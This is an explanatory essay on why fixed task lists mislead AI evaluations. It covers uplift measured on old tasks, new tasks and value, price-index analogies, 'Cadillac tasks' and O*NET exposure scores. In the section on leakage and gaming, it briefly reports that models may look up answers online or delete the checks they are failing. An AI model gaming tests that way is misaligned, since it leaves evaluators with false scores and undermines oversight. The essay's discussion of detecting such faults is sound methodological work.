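# Evaluating AI on work that AI is changing: why fixed lists of tasks mislead

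## What a task-based evaluation holds fixed

An AI evaluation is an organised attempt to find out what an AI system can do, or what happens when people use it. Most evaluations start from a list of tasks. A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as writing a memo or fixing a bug, although the boundaries between tasks are partly a choice. The evaluator draws up the list, decides how much each task counts, collects a score for each and adds up the scores.

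That list is drawn up on a particular date. An evaluator who keeps using it, assuming the same tasks in the same amounts, grouped and carried out in the same way, is working from a task snapshot. This is harmless as long as the work doesn't change. But people who get an AI system tend to rearrange their work around it, and the snapshot then describes how they worked before.

### Capability, uplift and impact

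A capability test measures whether a system can do something, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. No user takes part. The system answers each problem, and a program, a person or another AI model marks the answer.

An uplift study measures how much an AI system helps people. In the cleanest design, researchers randomly choose who may use the AI and then compare the two groups. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines the comparison as one with a "status quo" such as an internet search. The choice of status quo matters because a chatbot will look more useful compared with no tools than with a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the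 AI. Comparing people with the AI to people alone gives the uplift, and comparing them to the AI alone shows whether the people contributed anything.

The word "uplift" has several meanings. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some organisations use it for any gain in human performance and others for help to people who intend harm, while OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. For work, the useful meaning is the factor by which AI multiplies what a person or group gets done. A factor below 1 means the AI slowed them down.

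Impact forecasts estimate how AI will change output, wages or jobs. Forecasters can't compare the same economy with and without AI, so they combine estimates for single tasks. Many use an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's listed work AI could do or speed up. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) produces such scores and warns that exposure guarantees neither higher productivity nor lost jobs. Those outcomes also depend on what employers and customers do with the saved time.

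Safety researchers make much the same distinctions. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) separates capability, human interaction and systemic impact. A capability test can show whether a model produces false statements, but finding out whether readers believe them, and how public debate changes if they do, requires separate evidence.

### The weighted sum

Different as these evaluations are, the arithmetic is usually the same:

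result = Σ (weight of task i × score on task i)

An imaginary policy analyst works 40 hours a week, with 20 spent on memos, 12 on searching for sources and 8 in meetings. Each task is weighted by its share of her time, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If an AI system writes an acceptable memo 90% of the time, completes 60% of the searches and cannot attend meetings, its capability score on her job is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.63.

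An uplift study uses time saved instead of the success rate. If the AI saves an analyst 40% of the time on memos and 50% on searches, the sum is 0.35. Work that filled a 40-hour week now takes 26 hours, an uplift of 40/26, or about 1.54. A forecaster can use the same figure to estimate savings across the economy. If analysts earn 0.2% of all pay in the country and a saved hour is worth its wage, the saving is 0.07% of the national wage bill. The forecaster repeats this for every other occupation and adds up the results.

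Not every study needs the formula. A researcher who gives AI to half of a bank's branches and measures each branch's profit doesn't need a list of tasks, though someone still has to choose profit as the outcome.

Some evaluators take tasks from a standing catalogue of what occupations do. The main one is O\*NET, kept for the US Department of Labor. Others pay professionals to write up pieces of their own work, and still others collect what people ask chatbots. Records of chatbot use contain only the work that people already bring to a chatbot, so Wan and colleagues have a language model play the part of workers and write the missing requests.

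Weights may be shares of time, pay or value. A plain average also has weights, all of them equal. Evaluators also set weights by leaving things out, since anything omitted has a weight of zero. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, OpenAI chose occupations made up mostly of knowledge work, from sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output, and gave preference to the occupations with the largest total pay.

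To score a task, a program can check whether code runs, a language model can compare two answers, or researchers can time people as they work. Without any of these, the score is a person's or a model's estimate of the minutes saved.

Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, also writes a benchmark score as a weighted sum, over metrics rather than tasks, and observes that standard benchmarks assume fixed weights and an unchanging context. The cost of that assumption is easy to see if we write w for the weights, s for the scores and Δ for a change in either:

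change in result = Σ w Δs + Σ s Δw + Σ Δw Δs

A snapshot holds the weights fixed, so Δw is zero and only changes in the scores can affect the result. Suppose the analyst moves four hours a week from searching to memos because memos have become easy. Her weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the capability score for the job she now does rises from 0.63 to 0.66, although the AI has not changed. If she instead spends more of her week in meetings, and the weights become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the score falls to 0.48. The snapshot gives 0.63 in both cases. An evaluator who doesn't know where the hours went cannot tell whether that is too high or too low.

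### Five things that stop moving

A task-based evaluation holds several things fixed, most visibly the list of tasks. Suppose a shopkeeper who never had time to study her sales now asks a chatbot for a summary every Monday. She has also stopped typing up the stock sheet, because software reads the invoices. An evaluation that uses last year's list leaves out the Monday summary and gives the stock sheet the same weight as before.

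The list of tasks can also stay accurate while the time assigned to each becomes wrong. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, describe an economist who used to spend much of her time writing and debugging code. AI now does much of that work, so she has more time to refine her models and try alternative specifications. She still does every task on her old list, and her total hours may not have changed, so employment statistics can miss the shift.

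A task-based evaluation also holds fixed how tasks are grouped into steps. In Coyle and Poquiz's newsroom example, reporters once wrote the articles. AI now drafts much of the routine copy, and a smaller number of editors select, correct and fact-check it. The statistics still count these people as journalists. An evaluator who scores "write an article" and "edit an article" as separate items is dividing the work in a way the newsroom no longer does. Editing also changes when AI writes the draft, because the editor may have to check whether a quoted person ever said the words, something a reporter who had interviewed that person would already know.

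A task-based evaluation also holds fixed how people work without AI, which is harder to notice because it is built into the score. Evaluators measure time saved against a baseline, the time the work takes without AI. Suppose an office worker has written her routine letters with an AI assistant for two years. The folder of old letters she used to copy from is out of date, and she is out of practice. If an experiment takes the assistant away, she may well be slower than she was before she started using it. She may also use another one without telling the evaluators. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that once AI is part of everyday work, it is hard to decide what the comparison group should be doing and hard to keep that group from using AI.

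The last thing a task-based evaluation holds fixed is the standard for a good result. Answering a customer's email within two days was once decent service, but it is late when competitors' chatbots answer in a minute. Coyle and Poquiz expect AI to shift even what counts as "instruction" or "care". A benchmark keeps the standard its author set when writing it. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) lists the parts that stay the same from one run to the next: the task definition, the inputs, the reference answers and the scoring function.

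### How technology changes tasks

*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) sets out the task framework, in which making anything requires many tasks, and each task goes to the workers or machines with a comparative advantage in it. A smartphone, for example, needs design, chips, assembly, quality control and marketing, among other things. Craft workers, less skilled workers with computerised equipment, or robots could do the assembly.

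New technology can automate a task, as when a robot takes over welding. It can make people better at a task they keep: a better drill makes workers more productive at drilling and at nothing else. Or it can create tasks for people that did not exist before, such as the technical work that computer-assisted design made possible. (It can also improve a machine that already does the job, as when better inventory software replaces an older system.)

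A fixed list works well enough for the drill, since the task stays on the list and its score goes up. It works less well for automation, because the welding is still on the list but weights based on the hours people used to spend on it are no longer meaningful. New tasks are not on the list at all. This omission is serious for an impact forecast, because in the framework automation always lowers labour's share of income, while new tasks for people tend to raise it.

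The framework also explains how automation can change the mix of tasks in an occupation where nobody uses the new technology. Automation lowers the relative wage of the workers it displaces. Employers then find it worthwhile to give them tasks that other groups used to do, which affects those groups' wages and leads to further reassignment.

### Leakage, gaming and bad samples

People who distrust benchmarks often have a different fault in mind, such as leakage, where the test questions get into a model's training data and the model recalls the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes this from "benchmaxxing", in which developers optimise towards a benchmark without having seen its test set. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers leakage likely even when developers act in good faith, because a widely used test gradually selects for methods that suit it.

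Gaming means deliberately pursuing a score at the expense of the ability it is supposed to measure. Developers can game a test by tuning a system for it. Models can do something similar without being told to, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to watch for systems that look up answers online or delete the checks they are failing.

A test can also be unrepresentative from the start, for example if most of its tasks are programming but most workers are not programmers. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) checks for this by mapping benchmark tasks onto US occupations.

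Suppose an evaluator avoids all of these problems. In January she takes a random sample of what a law firm's staff do, keeps it secret, and tests an AI system that has no way to cheat. The firm then adopts the system, and by December the staff divide up their work differently and do things they never did before. Her sample is still secret and her scoring is still fair, but the sample is out of date because it represents the firm's work in January. New questions of the same kind would fix a leak, but they would still test the January work.

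Each fault needs a different check. A drop in the score after the questions are reworded suggests leakage. Reading the transcripts tends to reveal gaming. Comparing the list with the work as it was when the list was new can reveal a bad sample, and comparing it with the work today can reveal a stale one. One benchmark may fail several of these checks. Leakage and gaming generally push a score up, whereas a change in the work can move the true figure in either direction, as it did for the analyst.

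### Why evaluators use fixed lists anyway

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that nobody can test a system on every input or in every setting, so evaluators have to choose what to test. Good test sets can be expensive. Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's questions cost more than $500,000 to produce, against less than $1,000 for their own machine-written set, which they concede is of lower quality. Rerunning existing questions costs comparatively little, particularly if a program does the marking, and this is a strong reason to keep an old list. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot serve every purpose.

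Other people can also repeat a fixed test. Tasks that depend on live websites or software packages may break when those change, causing a system to fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Freezing the test environment prevents this but makes the test somewhat less realistic, which *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes as trading fidelity for reproducibility. Researchers who run trials with people also see value in fixed tasks. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed shared libraries of standard tasks so that results could be compared across studies.

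Comparability is, I think it fair to say on the evaluators' behalf, the best reason of all.

If the tasks and the system both change between two tests, a higher score could come from either. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) note that a typical benchmark gives the system its objective, the information it needs and the authority to act, and keeps the surroundings fixed. They object that this removes much of the difficulty of working in an organisation, but accept that holding those conditions constant can be essential for isolating technical skill. A buyer who wants to know whether this month's version does the same job better than last month's needs Δw to be zero. The comparison works until the best systems all score too high for the test to separate them, which evaluators call saturation.

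## Choosing the comparison: old tasks, new tasks or value

A buyer comparing two versions of an AI system can keep using last year's task list. An evaluator measuring how much AI has raised a person's output must first decide whether to use the mix of tasks people choose without AI or the mix they choose with it. The uplift she reports depends on this choice because AI speeds up some tasks far more than others.

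METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the options in a May 2026 note. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) provide the mathematics in *Formal Uplift*.

### Three measures of the same gain

Picture a person with T hours to spend, who chooses how often to do each task so as to get as much as she can of something. It could be profit, finished papers or her own satisfaction. Call it value, and write V for the value of a given mix of tasks. Each task takes a hours without AI and b hours with it. She does the task x times before she has AI and y times afterwards. Adding over all her tasks (Σ), the three measures are:

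uplift on old tasks = Σ a·x / Σ b·x

uplift on new tasks = Σ a·y / Σ b·y

uplift in value = V(y) / V(x)

Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a worker could do her former work with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer her present work would take without it. "New" tasks are all those she does now that AI is available, including tasks for which she doesn't use it. The policy analyst's uplift of 1.54 was on old tasks, because its weights came from her week before AI.

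Uplift in value is easy to define when value comes in natural units such as revenue. When V only ranks one mix of tasks above another, the ratio of two values is meaningless. In that case, Cunningham and Whitfill measure the gain by how many times more hours a worker would need without AI to do equally well.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day, writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Each takes an hour, and she does four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends half the day on each, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

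With AI, her old day's work would take 4 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 6 hours. The uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33%. Without AI, her new day's work would take 4 × 1 + 8 × 1 = 12 hours. The uplift on new tasks is 12/8, a gain of 50%.

The gain in value depends on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. METR assumes that value is the square root of (documents × pull requests), so she needs some of each. Under that rule, splitting the day equally is always best, so she does that. Value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

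The three figures differ more when AI changes the relative times of tasks more sharply. In METR's second example, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five, and AI cuts the pull request to one hour. The engineer used to write four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now writes four of each. Her old work would take 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours with AI, so the gain is 8/4.8 ≈ 1.67, or 67%. Her new work would take 4 + 20 = 24 hours without AI, so the gain is 24/8 = 3, or 200%. Value rises from √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, a gain of 124%.

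| | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests twice as fast | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Pull requests five times as fast | 67% | 124% | 200% |

Three evaluators could study the second engineer, make no errors, and report that AI raised her productivity by 67%, 124% and 200%.

### Why value lies between the other two

In both examples the gain in value falls between the other two figures. This holds generally if the person fills her T hours, picks the best mix that fits into them, and has constant returns, meaning that doubling the amount of everything doubles its value (V is homogeneous of degree one). The proof compares the mix she chose with others she could have chosen.

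The uplift on old tasks, L, is a lower bound on the uplift in value. With AI, she could do the old tasks in T/L hours, so in T hours she could do L times as much of each. Under constant returns, that would be worth L × V(x). She chose the new mix, y, instead, so it must be worth at least as much, and V(y)/V(x) is at least L.

For the upper bound, call the uplift on new tasks N. Without AI, the new tasks would take N × T hours, so in T hours she could have done 1/N of each. That would have been worth V(y)/N. She chose the old mix, so V(x) was at least that much, and V(y)/V(x) is at most N. Hence:

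uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The first engineer could have used AI to write 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests, worth 5.33, but the four documents and eight pull requests she chose were worth more. The three measures agree when she has no reason to change the mix. For example, if every pull request needed exactly one document, she would write 5⅓ of each and all three measures would be 33%.

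### The same problem in price statistics

Statistical offices have the same difficulty when they measure the cost of living. A price index compares the cost of a basket of goods at two dates, and somebody has to choose the basket. The Laspeyres index (1871) uses the goods people bought at the first date, and the Paasche index (1874) uses those they bought at the second. Over long periods, statisticians may also update the basket at intervals and link the results. If we replace prices with hours and goods with tasks, uplift on old tasks is one divided by the Laspeyres index, and uplift on new tasks is one divided by the Paasche index.

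In 1924 the economist Konüs defined a "true" cost-of-living index, which compares the least a household must spend at each date's prices to reach the same standard of living. Uplift in value corresponds to this index. In *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, Diewert (2021) sets out the proof that, with constant returns, the true index lies between the Paasche and Laspeyres indexes. The Laspeyres index uses a fixed basket, so it doesn't account for households buying more of whatever has become relatively cheap.

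The price literature also has a more convenient way to do the arithmetic. Many studies record how people divide their time but not how many documents they finish. Diewert (2020), in *Basic Index Number Theory*, writes both indices in terms of spending shares, and the same step works for time. If m is the speedup on a task, a/b, then:

uplift on old tasks = 1 / Σ (share of time before AI / m)

uplift on new tasks = Σ (share of time with AI × m)

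The first engineer spends half her day on each kind of work both before and after AI. Her speedup is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33 on the old tasks and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 on the new ones. The two differ because she now completes eight pull requests in half a day instead of four. A time diary can therefore look the same before and after AI even though the work has changed.

The two measures diverge when speedups vary a lot between tasks, as they do in practice. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that about 70% of the time a user saves comes from a single task.

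The Fisher index combines the two indices into one number by taking their geometric mean. For METR's two engineers, this gives √(1.33 × 1.5) = 1.41 and √(1.67 × 3) = 2.24, which are exactly the uplifts in value. Diewert proves that the Fisher index is exact for a family of objectives that includes METR's square-root rule. For other objectives, he recommends an average of this kind only if the two indices are fairly close, and they may be far apart for tasks that are worth doing only with AI.

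### Cadillac tasks

Suppose an engineer has a coding agent build a dashboard in 15 minutes. Building it by hand would have taken 40 hours, so she would never have done it. The dashboard is worth about as much to her team as one hour of her ordinary work, and the team needs only one. She spends the other 7¾ hours of her workday as she did before.

Her uplift on old tasks is 1, because AI didn't help with them. The day's work took her 8 hours and would have taken 47¾ without AI, so her uplift on new tasks is about 6. The value she produced in those 8 hours was equivalent to 8¾ ordinary hours of work, an uplift of 1.09. The Fisher index would give 2.4.

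METR calls such work a "Cadillac task" because the person does it only when AI has made it quick, and the gain in value is much smaller than the time saved. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, a draft by Cunningham (2026), introduced the image, comparing the effect of AI to selling Cadillacs at the price of Toyotas rather than making all cars cheaper. Cunningham gives his own literature reviews as an example. Five minutes a day with ChatGPT might produce reviews that would have taken him eight hours, so he appears to do 16 hours' work in an eight-hour day.

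Time saved on such tasks can exceed their value by any factor. If the dashboard were elaborate enough to take 400 hours by hand, the uplift on new tasks would rise from 6 to 51, but the dashboard would still be worth one hour. This gap is possible because nobody had to decide that the dashboard was worth 400 hours of work. For a task that a person could not do at all without AI, the uplift on new tasks is infinite.

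Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once a model could produce a working app at the first attempt. Months of work now took minutes. They argue against inferring a massive rise in his productivity, because he had built almost no apps before, which is evidence that they were worth little relative to the work they required.

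But his earlier choice shows only that an app was worth less than the months it would have taken. He would also have passed up an app worth three weeks of work, and getting that app in minutes is a large gain. So a task that is new since AI isn't necessarily a Cadillac task, and an evaluator has to find out what the task is worth to know whether it is one.

To compare periods before and after a new product appears, economists estimate its reservation price, the price just high enough that nobody would buy it, and use that for the period before it existed. An evaluator can do something similar for a new task by asking, "What is the most time you would have spent on this without AI?" The engineer would answer one hour for the dashboard. Using one hour instead of 40 lowers the uplift on new tasks from 6 to 1.09, the same as the uplift in value. Both figures for the dashboard are guesses about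 a situation the engineer never faced.

METR (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate uplift. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of work without AI, and METR divided that by the time the staff actually spent. The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13, depending on the person. In a small check, one staff member said that 3.5 of 8 pull requests, accounting for about 47% of the estimated time, would not have been done without AI. METR therefore treats the factors as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

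Epoch AI, a research organisation, applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For 8% of the days core contributors worked in the second quarter of 2026, it estimated that the day's work would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this only as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI "would build less, or build differently".

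Cadillac tasks may also help explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while measured national productivity grows modestly. Cunningham and Whitfill call this a partial explanation, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* suggests it may be a better one than measurement error. It is still a conjecture, because a handful of pull requests from one person cannot show how common such tasks are across an economy.

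### When the ordering fails

Much office work does not have constant returns. The policy analyst, for example, may have a fixed number of memos to write, however quickly she writes them. With AI, the work that used to fill her 40-hour week takes 26 hours. Suppose she does the same work and spends the 14 spare hours meeting people whom the policies affect. Her uplift on old tasks is still 40/26, or 1.54. Without AI, her new week would take 40 + 14 = 54 hours, so her uplift on new tasks is 54/40, or 1.35. Her uplift on new tasks, the supposed upper bound, is therefore lower than her uplift on old tasks, the supposed lower bound, even though her choices are rational.

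Both ratios use the same 14 hours, but one divides them by 26 and the other by 40. Cunningham and Whitfill also give a version of the inequality in hours saved, which replaces the assumption of constant returns with the assumption that every hour left over from the listed tasks is worth the same amount. For the analyst, both ends of this inequality are 14 hours. When part of the workload is fixed, hours saved is the safer figure to report.

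Diewert gives a way to predict the reversal. The Laspeyres index is normally above the Paasche because people buy more of what has become cheaper. The matching condition for AI is that the tasks AI speeds up most are also the ones people have increased most. The analyst increased only her meetings, which AI doesn't speed up at all. An evaluator who has counts from both periods can check this condition before quoting a range.

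With diminishing returns, a gain in value measured in money can fall outside the range even when the two time measures are in the normal order. If producing twice as much of everything raised revenue by only 41%, the first engineer's revenue would rise by 19%, well below the 33% on old tasks. Measured in time, her gain would still be 41%, because without AI she would have needed 41% more hours to earn as much.

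The ordering also depends on people knowing where AI helps them. Suppose an employer values documents and pull requests equally, in any mix, and each takes an engineer an hour without AI. AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the reverse. She switches from four of each a day to eight pull requests. Her old mix would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 33%. Her new mix takes eight hours with or without AI, so the uplift on new tasks and the gain in value are both zero. If she had known which task AI sped up, she could have written 16 documents a day.

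Such mistakes are common enough to worry about. In an early 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). People may also knowingly choose a slow method, for instance to practise with a tool they expect to need next year.

People can also misjudge how often the AI is wrong, which distorts the measured time as well as the choice of task. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who use AI for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes. Their measured uplifts are 2.6 and 15, although the second analyst has only passed the errors on to someone else.

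Lijo tested the idea with an AI model as the checker. When he told it that the drafts had errors a tenth as often as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When he gave it the true rate, it let none through. The experiment shows how a false belief about the error rate can make work both faster and worse, though it cannot show how people behave. The hours counted for work with AI should include the time spent checking and the time later lost to errors that checking misses.

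A further condition is that the same objective governs both the old choice and the new one, but workers and employers may have different objectives. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* points out that workers can use saved time for leisure on the job or for tasks they find more fulfilling, and that productivity figures don't measure these benefits. If the first engineer does her usual four documents and four pull requests in six hours and rests for two, her uplift on old tasks is 33%, but her employer gets no extra output.

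Objectives also change over time. A firm that wanted new features last year may want documentation for a regulator this year, and its engineers will move towards documents even though AI speeds up only the pull requests. Uplift on old tasks is then still a lower bound on the gain judged by last year's priorities, and uplift on new tasks is an upper bound on the gain judged by this year's. But these are two different gains. For households whose tastes change, Diewert suggests measuring the cost of living once by the old tastes and once by the new, then taking the geometric mean. An evaluator could do the same, or report both gains.

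Finally, evaluators have to agree on where one task ends and the next begins. Suppose a translator spends ten hours a week translating documents, both before and after she gets a chatbot. Before, she translated only contracts, which the chatbot doesn't help with. Now she spends five hours on contracts and five on casual emails that nobody used to have translated, and the chatbot makes the emails five times faster. An evaluator who looks only at her chatbot records and treats translation as one task will put the uplift on old tasks at 5. If contracts and emails count as separate tasks, the uplift on old tasks is 1 and the uplift on new tasks is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. Treating translation as one task therefore puts the uplift on old tasks, which should be a lower bound, above the upper bound of 3.

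METR makes this objection to a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory, who put the productivity gain from Anthropic's chatbot Claude at roughly 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for O\*NET tasks that carry about 11% of wages, took the time saved on those tasks as 80%, and combined the two figures using Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small gains. METR thinks 17% is probably too high, although it might look like a lower bound because the weights come from work before AI. The 80% comes from particular requests to Claude, and an O\*NET task such as rewriting material in another language covers many kinds of work. If people have moved within that category towards the work Claude does fastest, Claude saves less than 80% of the time on their old work.

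### Matching the measure to the decision

A manager who asks how many people she needs for the work her team did before AI is asking about old tasks. If the uplift on those tasks is 33%, six engineers can do what eight did, provided customers want the same output and the work divides neatly. Uplift on new tasks would mislead her badly, because a measurement from an afternoon of dashboard work might suggest that one engineer could replace six.

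Suppose an AI company's safety policy promises stricter safeguards once AI doubles the pace of its research. The relevant measure is uplift in value, with research progress as the value, but the company may not need to estimate it directly if it lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks. In that case, the company has crossed the threshold if the uplift on old tasks is above 2. It has not crossed the threshold if the uplift on new tasks is below 2. If the two uplifts are 1.67 and 3, as in METR's second example, the company has to estimate value directly. The choice of measure can easily decide whether the threshold counts as crossed, since technical workers in METR's survey reported a median gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value.

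Someone deciding whether to buy an AI system also needs to know the uplift in value, minus the price and the cost of extra errors. Lijo accounts for the errors by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it breaks even, before its price, when each extra error takes 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to fix. Asking users what they would pay is less reliable. The median respondent in METR's survey would have given up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because most of the value goes to employers.

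Forecasters have the least to go on, because there is no new mix of tasks to observe until people adopt a system. Cunningham calculates how much output rises if AI makes tasks that take up 10% of working time five times faster. The rise is 8.7% if people need all their tasks in fixed proportions, 17.5% if they keep dividing their time as before, and 40% if they switch readily to the faster tasks (an elasticity of substitution of 2). Forecasters also have to know when the 10% was recorded. Under the assumptions of the proof, output rises by at least 8.7% if the 10% was recorded before AI, and by at most 40% if it was recorded afterwards.

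| Question | Measure | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing: how many people would last year's work need now? | Uplift on old tasks | Include time for checking and repairs, and ask whether demand for the work has changed. |
| Safety threshold: has AI multiplied research progress by a set factor? | Uplift in value | The answer is yes if uplift on old tasks exceeds the factor and no if uplift on new tasks falls short of it. In between, estimate value directly. |
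| Purchase: is the system worth its price? | Uplift in value to the buyer | Subtract the cost of extra errors. If the savings on old tasks alone cover the price, the case is already made. |
| Forecast: how much more will people produce once they adopt AI? | Uplift in value | Use uplift on old tasks as a lower bound and state how readily people are assumed to switch tasks. |
| Outage: how long would present work take if the AI stopped working? | Uplift on new tasks | Leave out work that people would drop rather than do by hand. |

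## Drawing up the list of tasks

Evaluators need a list of tasks to measure uplift on old or new tasks, and to make forecasts for people who have not yet used an AI system. They can make the list by watching people work, but a ready-made catalogue is cheaper and covers every occupation, so many forecasters start from O\*NET. Their results depend heavily on how they use it. Two research teams relied on the same judgements about what computers could do, but one put the share of US jobs at high risk of automation at 47% by counting whole occupations, while the other put it at 9% by counting individual workers.

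### How O\*NET becomes an exposure score

O\*NET groups about 55,000 job titles into roughly 900 occupations and lists the tasks in each. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) count 18,796 entries in version 30.2. An entry is usually one sentence that starts with a verb. For restaurant hosts, Wan and colleagues quote "Receive and record patrons' dining reservations." A host could do that with a pen and a diary, or by correcting what an automated phone line has entered into a booking system. The entry fits both, so the wording of a task can stay accurate long after the work has changed.

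The weights come from the O\*NET survey, in which workers report whether each task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it, but not how long it takes. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) turn the answers into weights by estimating how many times a year people do each task and assuming that every occurrence takes equally long. A daily task therefore gets 260 times the weight of a yearly one. An office manager who spends ten minutes a day on the post and six weeks a year on the budget would appear to spend 260 times as long on the post, although she spends more than five times as long on the budget. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare, lengthy work. Many other studies weight all tasks equally.

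New versions of O\*NET come out about four times a year. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve updates since 2023, which have added, dropped and re-rated tasks. But each update covers only some occupations, so the newest version still contains entries that are several years old.

Researchers compute an occupation's exposure score by rating each of its tasks and taking a weighted average of the ratings. Under the most widely used scheme, a task is exposed if an AI system could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose system would be enough, ½ if the system would also need extra software or access to the organisation's data, and 0 if the task is not exposed.

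Suppose a chatbot can halve the time the policy analyst spends on memos, and could do the same for her searches if somebody connected it to her department's archive. It can't help with meetings. Memos, searches and meetings have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If searches count half because the chatbot isn't connected to the archive, her exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. It would be 0.5 if searches didn't count and 0.8 if they counted fully.

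Mouchel and colleagues point out that data can't settle how much credit to give, because that depends on how much unrealised potential one chooses to count as exposure today. The choice has large effects. Their main index counts fewer exposed workers than the standard 2023 ratings do when they give half credit, but more when they give none.

### From 47% of jobs to 9%

The best-known estimate comes from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2016), whose *The Future of Employment* first circulated in 2013. With machine-learning specialists, they looked at the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each occupation as a whole, rather than its individual tasks, as fully automatable or not. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. It used nine O\*NET measures of how much an occupation depends on things that computers did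 badly, such as working with the hands in cramped spaces, being original, and persuading or caring for people.

The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. Frey and Osborne called a probability above 70% high risk, and the occupations in that group employed 47% of US workers. They were estimating which jobs technology might be able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. Many readers mistook the 47% for a forecast of job losses, which also depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance.

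Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks. They used an international survey in which workers described their own tasks. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with the answers, then predicted a separate risk for each worker. Only 9% of US workers had a predicted risk above 70%.

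Some of that fall comes from the cut-off. Imagine ten clerks in an occupation with a risk of 80%. Frey and Osborne's method counts all ten as high-risk. If the clerks are scored individually, and five have a risk of 95% and five have a risk of 65%, the average is still 80%, but only five count as high-risk. The 9% figure also relies on the hand-made labels for the original 70 occupations, so it isn't an independent check on them.

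Recent data support the objection that workers in the same occupation do different work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed US workers the ten activities that O\*NET ranks as most important in their occupation and asked which ones they did regularly. On average, workers picked 4.7. An evaluator who assigns a worker the full list for her occupation is therefore likely to rate much work that she doesn't do.

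*Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), by the US technology think tank ITIF, compares Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities with employment from 2013 to the end of 2021. Employment tended to shrink more in occupations with higher predicted risk, but the correlation was only 0.26. Employment of insurance underwriters, whom ITIF puts at the top of the risk ranking, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, at the bottom, fell by 8.9%. Two occupations prove little, and Frey and Osborne had not promised a forecast of employment. But the weak correlation is a good reason not to use their probabilities to forecast it.

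The labels are also out of date. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) examine how far robots and language models have reduced the obstacles to automation that Frey and Osborne identified. Frey and Osborne's classifier treated originality as protection against automation, which is hard to defend now that language models write advertising copy and design websites.

### Rating tasks for language models

Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, went back to individual tasks in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They had people and the language model GPT-4 rate O\*NET entries by whether AI could halve the time the work takes. They estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. These figures aren't comparable with the 47% or the 9%, because a task counts as exposed if AI could make it twice as fast, even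 if a person still does it.

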